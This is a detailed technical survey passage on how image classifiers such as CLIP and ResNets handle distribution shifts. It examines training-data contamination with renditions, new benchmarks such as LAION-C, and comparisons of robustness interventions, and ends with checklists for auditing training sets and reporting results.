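The effect of dataset size is harder to determine, because OpenAI's CLIP learned from about seven times as many images as the models in this experiment. The team also trained models on 4, 16, 30 and 45 million natural images and compared each with a model trained on the same number of random LAION images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the models trained on natural images reached about 40% of the other models' accuracy, and this share hardly changed with size. The result therefore probably holds for larger collections too, but confirming that would require training on one.

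These experiments correct the conclusion of the pruning study. CLIP needed renditions in its training data, though it did not need images closely resembling those in the test. The result also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' decision not to count the Instagram network's success as evidence of robustness, although data from LAION cannot establish what the Instagram pictures contained.

Someone who needs to sort sketches can still use CLIP, since it doesn't matter for that task whether CLIP learned to recognize them from other sketches. But a high score on ImageNet-R is weak evidence of how CLIP will handle a kind of picture that is rare on the web, such as the output of a new medical scanner, because CLIP was trained on renditions.

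### How many renditions to include

The team also used the two collections to test mixtures in different proportions, keeping the total number of images fixed. A mixture did better overall than either kind alone. The paper is inconsistent about the best ratio of renditions to natural images: the text recommends between 1:3 and 1:1, while the plot's caption gives 1:1 to 3:1. The accuracies in the table don't show which is right, because even the collection with the most renditions had about 2.6 natural images for each one.

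The best mixture depends on the use. The team weighted natural and rendition tests equally, but someone whose pictures are mostly photographs would want fewer renditions.

A second experiment added renditions to a fixed number of natural images. Models trained with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the rendition tests. Models evidently learn something useful for drawings from natural images, but they learn it much more efficiently from renditions. The result for the random part of LAION in the table supports this. The team estimated that this part contained only 4.5 to 8 million clear renditions, yet the model trained on it scored within about a point of the one trained on the mixture with 13 million.

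### Learning one style from others

LAION-Natural leaves out every kind of rendition. In practice, a model is more likely to have been trained on several styles before it encounters a new one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller datasets whose contents they could control. They trained CLIP models mostly on captioned ImageNet photographs, with some images in chosen DomainNet styles, and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

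| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles, but not on DomainNet's sketches, raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, a little over two fifths of the total gain in the table. Variety therefore helps with a style that is missing from the training data, but less than examples of that style do. How much it helps also depends on how closely the styles are related. The models failed on DomainNet's quick doodles no matter how many other styles they had trained on.

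In the third row, adding some sketches surprisingly made the model slightly worse at recognizing others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assume that any sketch showed one of the classes it had already seen as sketches. When the added sketches showed classes that were not possible answers, this assumption could no longer produce a wrong answer, and accuracy rose by 8.8 points. Partial contamination can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

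In the same study, classifiers trained with labels also became more robust when their training images were more varied, but CLIP consistently did better. This lends some support to the idea that captions help once a collection contains many styles. Fang and colleagues could not test that idea because they had captions only for photographs.

### LAION-C

Another response to contamination is to build tests from pictures that are rare even on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this for artificial corruptions. They searched LAION for noise, blur and the other corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images, so ImageNet-C is no longer a clear shift for web-trained models. Their replacement distorts ImageNet validation photographs in six ways:

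- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small pictures of matching color.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the color channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.

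Each distortion has five strengths. The team combined 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the test too. With 273 photographs per broad class, the test has about 131,000 distorted images.

Nineteen people classified 600 images each. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click an icon. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of EVA-G, a large vision transformer; GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024; and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Guessing would give about 6%.

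| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
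| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on unfamiliar images. The averages support this, but most of EVA-G's lead comes from the last three distortions. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and the team suspects that models then rely on the background that is still visible. A correct answer reached this way does not mean the model recognized the object. The "best person" is also a composite, since each participant saw only two of the six distortions.

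It is less certain that LAION-C's distortions are new to the models. Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that they are. First, they found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. Second, models do worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Third, by a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is farther from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). But models may do worse only because the distortions hide much of the image, and the distance shows only that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. Photomosaics and glitch art exist on the web, and the team based its glitch effect on a publicly available program for making glitch art.

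The training method may also expose a model to a distortion that is absent from the training pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that some models handle covered objects well because they were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. BEiT v2, a transformer trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers, which would fit this explanation, but its score of 11.8% on geometric shapes does not.

To measure how much familiarity can matter, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on more than 336,000 training photographs altered with LAION-C's six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, which shows that most of the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. The gain also means that LAION-C will stop working as a test of unfamiliar images if developers train on it, and Li and colleagues ask them not to.

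LAION-C can replace ImageNet-C but not ImageNet-R, because it contains no drawings, toys or other renditions. The LAION-C paper also does not test whether scores on the benchmark predict performance on any natural shift.

### Other tests, and models with private data

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tests CLIP on 33 existing datasets and scores each by how far it is from CLIP's training data. It also uses unlearning, a kind of training that removes selected material from what a model has learned, to simulate styles that were absent from CLIP's training data. This takes much less compute than training a new model without those styles, but it is a valid substitute only if unlearning actually removes what the model learned about them.

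*OODBench* (2026) extends such testing to general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. It selects unfamiliar images mostly automatically, with little human checking, and its questions get progressively harder. The limited checking is a risk, given how many wrong labels Guo found among the hard images in ImageNet-Hard.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of many of these models because it is private. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, looked for signs of contamination in a model's answers instead. They deliberately trained open models on popular test sets and found that existing detection methods either missed this or gave inconsistent results. Their own method makes controlled changes to the content of test items, and a model that has memorized the originals does badly on the changed versions.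 This can reveal leaked test questions, but it would probably not flag a model that has only seen many other sketches.

### How to audit a training set

1. Define the kind of picture that the test treats as unfamiliar, and decide in advance how to label borderline cases such as tattoos, toys and sculptures.
2. Have at least two people label a random sample of the training images without seeing a classifier's suggestions. Finding no such picture among *n* images does not mean that there are none, since the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 3,000 images without a sketch, a collection of 400 million could still contain 400,000.
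3. Search the training set for exact and near duplicates of the test images, and report accuracy with and without them.
4. Train a classifier on the labeled sample and apply it to the whole training set. Give both a strict count and an ordinary one, because they can differ by a factor of two or more. Apply the classifier to the test set as well, and remove images of the wrong kind.
5. Check every component that somebody else trained, such as a text encoder, because its training data may contain the same kind of picture.
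6. Train one model without the pictures in question and another on a random selection of the same size, and compare them on both ordinary and shifted images. If the full training set is too expensive, repeat the comparison at several smaller sizes and see whether the result is stable.
7. If the training data is private, report the score as accuracy on that kind of picture, and do not claim that the model is robust to unfamiliar ones.

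## Comparing each intervention across all the shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues summarize their experiments in a table with a row for each of the four interventions and a column for each dataset. They call it a highly simplified account. One of its cells depends on whether the Instagram network's success on renditions counts as robustness.

| Intervention | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
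|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

A plus means the team found evidence for the intervention. A minus means they found evidence against it or no evidence, so a harmful method and one with no visible effect get the same sign. The three cells marked "not tested" are blank in the original because the team tested only augmentation on the storefronts. No intervention has a plus in every column.

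A shorter version in the paper's conclusion omits ImageNet-A and the storefronts. In that version, augmentation has one minus instead of three and looks just as reliable as larger models.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, is the only dataset where augmentation has a minus and the other three interventions have a plus. The table gives accuracies in percent.

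| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2 |
| With adversarial training | 1.7 |
| With style transfer | 2.0 |
| With DeepAugment | 3.5 |
| With AugMix | 3.8 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9 |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 6.2 |
| With CBAM | 6.9 |
| With ImageNet-21K pretraining | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-152 with squeeze-and-excitation | 9.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d | 10.2 |
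| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 11.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 with Instagram pretraining | 45.4 |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |

The best augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.7 points, while ResNet-152 got a plus for a gain of 3.9 points. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how large a gain must be to get a plus. A gain of 1.7 points is about 130 of the 7,500 photographs, which is too many to be chance, so the minus for augmentation means a small effect rather than no effect.

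All the gains over ResNet-50 may be slightly inflated, because the photographs were selected using ResNet-50 and almost any change to it should make it classify a few of them correctly. ResNeXt-101 wasn't used to select the photographs, and augmentation added only 1.3 points on that network.

The table also contains a large effect that none of the four claims covers. Res2Net-50, a redesigned ResNet whose blocks process detail at several scales, has about as many layers as ResNet-50 but scored higher than ResNet-152 and the much larger ResNeXt-101. The paper does not report whether these networks had the same training, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

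### What the signs leave out

The signs don't show how often the interventions raised the score on shifted images. The next table gives each intervention's improvement over a plain ResNet-50 in points, where positive numbers are better. The ImageNet-C column uses mean corruption error, and the last column covers the storefronts in France.

| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | France |
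|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 instead | 7.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.0 | – |
| Attention module | 6.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | – |
| AugMix | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepAugment | 16.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Style transfer | 7.4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 5.4 | 2.0 | −2.6 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 10.9 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | – |

(The attention module is CBAM, except on DeepFashion Remixed, where the team used squeeze-and-excitation.)

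Only three of the 33 numbers are negative. AugMix improved the score on all six datasets. ResNet-152 and ImageNet-21K pretraining each did better than the plain ResNet-50 on every dataset the team tried them on, including each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and each of the eight shifted sets of clothes. If "helped" only means that a model did better on shifted images, some interventions helped on every shift the team tested them on.

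The minuses for DeepFashion Remixed reflect a stricter standard than the one used for ImageNet-R, so the two columns are not directly comparable. ResNet-152 raised the average score by 2.0 points on shifted images but by 2.4 on unshifted ones, so Hendrycks and colleagues treat the gain as general improvement. On ImageNet-R, they give the same network a plus for its lower error and smaller gap, although its effective robustness there is about zero.

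The row for larger models would change completely if the table applied one standard throughout. It would have a plus in every tested column if that standard were accuracy on shifted images, but hardly any if it were effective robustness, because larger networks with ordinary training help define the baseline for that measure.

Other signs also depend on the score:

- On ImageNet-R, self-attention's minus would become a weak plus if only CBAM's error counted.
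- Pretraining on ImageNet-21K would get a weak plus on ImageNet-R by error or gap, but not by effective robustness.
- On DeepFashion Remixed, squeeze-and-excitation was the only method that narrowed the gap. It did so by raising the shifted score by 0.2 points and lowering the familiar one by 0.2, which is too little to mean anything.
- The plus for augmentation on ImageNet-R is the most secure sign in that column, because it holds by error, gap and effective robustness.

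### Signs that rest on one model

Many cells are based on only one or two methods from a family. For example, CBAM represents self-attention on Real Blurry Images, where it classified only 22 more of the 1,000 photographs correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

On DeepFashion Remixed, the evidence for larger models, self-attention and pretraining comes from one network each. Such evidence is fragile. When Basart repeated the test, pretraining no longer helped with the shifted clothes.

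The augmentation row has the opposite problem because it combines methods whose results differ. AugMix lowered the error in France and DeepAugment raised it, but the row shows a single minus for both. Adversarial training, which the team also counts as augmentation, raised the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 94.0. The row still has a plus for ImageNet-C because it covers only "diverse" augmentation.

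The evidence for larger models on ImageNet-C is stronger. In separate experiments with different code, the mean corruption error fell from 80.6 for ResNet-50 to 74.0 for ResNet-152 and 68.5 for a 500-layer ResNet. But ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in the main experiments, 3.9 points lower than in the separate ones. This difference is more than half the gain from using ResNet-152, and it would distort any comparison of models from different code.

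Counting the Instagram network would change only pretraining's result on ImageNet-R, from a minus to a plus. Pretraining and larger models would then have the same results, each failing only on DeepFashion Remixed. Conclusions about both would therefore depend heavily on DeepFashion Remixed, whose labels and scores have unexplained problems.

### How much the table proves

According to the table, no intervention the team tested made models more robust on every dataset they tried it on, if "more robust" means more than a general improvement. A method they didn't test might still do so.

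A method's failure to help on every shift is also partly a result of testing on several datasets. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of helping on any given shift, independently of the others. Its chance of helping on all of five datasets is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and its chance of helping on all of ten is about 11%. A fairly dependable method will usually fail somewhere if researchers try enough shifts, so how often and how badly it fails is more informative than whether it ever fails.

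The table also does not show that combinations fail. The team tested DeepAugment with AugMix on four of the six datasets, but not on the clothes or the storefronts. They also did not combine augmentation with Instagram pretraining, although on ResNeXt-101 augmentation gave the lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (44.5 against 51.7) and pretraining did much better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

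### A test with 85,000 models

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including five architectures, four kinds of standard augmentation, and pretraining on ImageNet.

They describe each image *x* by a list of attributes *y*, such as an object's shape and color. A shift changes how common the combinations of attributes are, but not what an image with given attributes looks like:

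$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = p_{\text{train}}(y)\,p(x\mid y), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y) = p_{\text{test}}(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In the test images, all combinations are equally common. The team created three kinds of shift by changing the training images. For a model that has to name shapes, they would look like this:

- Spurious correlation: nearly all the squares in training are red and nearly all the hearts are blue, so the model can use color instead of shape.
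- Low-data drift: only a handful of training images contain anything red.
- Unseen data shift: no training image contains anything red.

ImageNet-R resembles an unseen data shift, but it is harder than the kind Wiles and colleagues define. Their definition requires the training images to include at least two values of the attribute that changes, so that a model can learn to ignore it. ImageNet's training set is almost entirely photographs, so a model has little chance to learn that style doesn't matter. DeepFashion Remixed has the same difficulty because each recorded attribute has only one value in training. This may be one reason no method helped much on that dataset.

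The team used six datasets. Four show simple objects, such as colored shapes or toys, and the others are Camelyon17, the tumor images, and iWildCam, photographs from wildlife cameras. Pretraining and augmentation brought large gains in many cases, but the best method changed with the shift:

- With spurious correlations, the best method was learned augmentation. It trains a second network, based on a method called CycleGAN, to change one attribute of an image and leave the rest alone, for example to turn a red square blue.
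- With low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet was best.
- With unseen data, pretraining and the usual ImageNet augmentation (random crops and color changes) had the best typical rank.

The best method also changed with the dataset. For unseen data, pretraining worked best on the four sets of simple objects. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN, which trains a network not to encode which hospital an image came from, did better. On iWildCam, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and a simple network with 3 million performed best, so these results don't suggest a rule about model size.

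Individual augmentations were just as inconsistent. Random color changes were essential on two of the sets of colored shapes but hurt on Camelyon17. Inverting the colors helped on two datasets and hurt on three. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an augmentation works if it imitates real variation in the images, and otherwise may waste part of the network's capacity. This fits the results on renditions and storefronts, since repainting a photograph imitates a change of style but not of country.

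Even the choice of label mattered. All the methods were almost perfect at naming the color of drawn shapes when some shapes were left out of training, but not at naming the shapes when some colors were left out. A result for "unseen data shift" in general would therefore have been meaningless even within this simple dataset.

### Plain training as a baseline

Wiles and colleagues contrast their gains with the findings of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reported that special training methods hardly improved on plain training, which just minimizes the average loss over all the training images. That paper's project, DomainBed, compares methods for domain generalization, in which a model learns from several sources of images, such as photographs and paintings, and then classifies images from another source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks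 on seven datasets with nine methods, including plain training.

The table gives percent accuracy on the unfamiliar source for five methods on five of the datasets. CORAL, MMD and DANN are designed to make a network's internal representations of images from different sources similar. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images from different sources.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
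|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 77.7 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| MMD | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |

Each of the four special methods was the best of the five on at least one dataset and worse than plain training on at least one other. No method in the study beat plain training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that they do not claim the methods could never do better.

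Part of the apparent disagreement with Wiles and colleagues comes from different baselines. Plain training in DomainBed means fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 with strong augmentation, except on the two datasets of handwritten digits. Wiles and colleagues compare everything with a plain ResNet, so they count pretraining and augmentation as improvements. Like DomainBed, they report limited gains from specialized domain generalization methods, which rarely do much better than ordinary augmentation.

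The meaning of "pretraining" also differs between studies. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether more data helps a network that already learns from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, while Wiles and colleagues tested whether those photographs help a network classify toys or tumor cells. Large gains in the second study therefore do not contradict small gains in the first.

DomainBed results also depend heavily on how researchers choose each method's settings. Plain training averaged 67.0% with settings chosen on images from the training sources and 68.9% with settings chosen on the test source, which a real user could not do. That difference is larger than the lead of any special method. The effect was greatest on a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors. Invariant risk minimization, a method designed for such cases, scored 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings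 on the training sources and 70.2% when they used the test source. Plain training scored 52.0% and 58.5%, so a paper that used the test source without saying so could have reported a lead of almost 12 points.

### Real-world shifts and fine-tuned networks

Koh and colleagues released WILDS in 2020 to test models on shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and satellite images taken later. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that existing methods proved inadequate for such shifts on the ten WILDS datasets. Wiles and colleagues note that the largest gains on WILDS came from larger models and better augmentation.

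In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built classifiers the usual way, by taking networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuning them for other tasks. They tested more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets and found no method that was best everywhere.

They plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on shifted ones for each pair and saw four patterns. In some pairs, the networks lay along a rising line, as Taori's and Miller's teams had found. In others, networks with nearly the same familiar accuracy had very different shifted accuracy. In the remaining pairs, either every network failed on the shifted images or the two accuracies had no clear relation.

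Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on shifted data fall systematically as accuracy on familiar data rose, but Teney and colleagues did. How Wenzel and colleagues chose their networks may explain the difference. They tried many training settings and kept four combinations, including those that gave the best models. Teney and colleagues argue that such selection can hide an inverse relation between the two accuracies.

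Augmentation during fine-tuning usually improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, especially when there were few training images. But Wiles and colleagues had found that standard augmentation did poorly with small training sets. Most of their models had no pretraining, which may explain the difference.

Architecture made some difference. A vision transformer (ViT-B) and a ResNet-50 had the same average error on familiar images, 12.4%, but on shifted images the transformer's error was 38.4% and the ResNet's was 40.6%. However, the transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K as well as ImageNet, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

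The study also found that networks with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs tended to do better on shifted images after fine-tuning. Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet added little to that prediction, which limits what we can conclude from those test sets. The best predictor of accuracy on a shifted dataset was accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task.

### Several shifts at once

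Hendrycks and colleagues did not include combinations of shifts in their controlled tests. Jeon and colleagues studied the three shifts defined by Wiles and colleagues, both alone and in combination, using 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. In one of their examples, shape and object color are correlated in the training data, and some background colors are missing from it.

The study varies three attributes in each of five datasets. Each of the three shifts can affect any of the three attributes, which gives 9 single shifts per dataset. There are four ways to combine two or three shifts, and the study tests six assignments of attributes for each, adding 24 more. That makes 33 cases per dataset and 165 across the five. Three datasets with natural shifts bring the total to 168.

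Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones did little further harm. In such cases, testing each shift separately can give a fair idea of the combined result.

Jeon and colleagues are more optimistic than Hendrycks and colleagues about general methods. They report that a model that did better on one shift tended to do better on others, and that simple augmentation was best overall. The difference is probably partly due to Jeon and colleagues making most of their shifts by rearranging the same images, which gives the shifts more in common than cartoons and French storefronts have. A model that is better in general would also do better on many shifts. A method can be best on average and still fail on particular datasets, as augmentation did on Camelyon17 in some of the tests by Wiles and colleagues.

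### How to report a new intervention

1. Choose the shifts before running the tests, and include different kinds, such as new ordinary photographs, a change of style, a change of place and an artificial corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Augmentation has a plus on both, so those two alone would have missed all its failures.
2. Compare the new method with a strong baseline that has the same architecture, pretraining, ordinary augmentation and training length. In DomainBed, careful plain training beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points, more than most of the special methods gained over it.
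3. Give the baseline and the new method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and say which images determined the choice. If they came from the test set, label the result clearly and limit the attempts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 per method.
4. Keep one shifted dataset untouched until all the choices are final.
5. Publish the familiar and shifted accuracy of every model, along with those of ordinary models of several sizes. Readers can then calculate the gap, effective robustness and relative robustness themselves.
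6. Repeat the whole procedure several times, including the search for settings and the split of the data, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did. Repeating only the final training run leaves out the luck involved in finding good settings.
7. Report the number of images in each test set and a margin of error for each difference. For two models tested on the same images, also publish how many images only one of them got right.
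8. Show the result for every shift as well as the average. If a summary needs symbols, use different ones for "better", "worse", "unclear" and "not tested", and apply the same score in every column.
9. Test the new method together with the best existing ones, to find out whether the gains add up.
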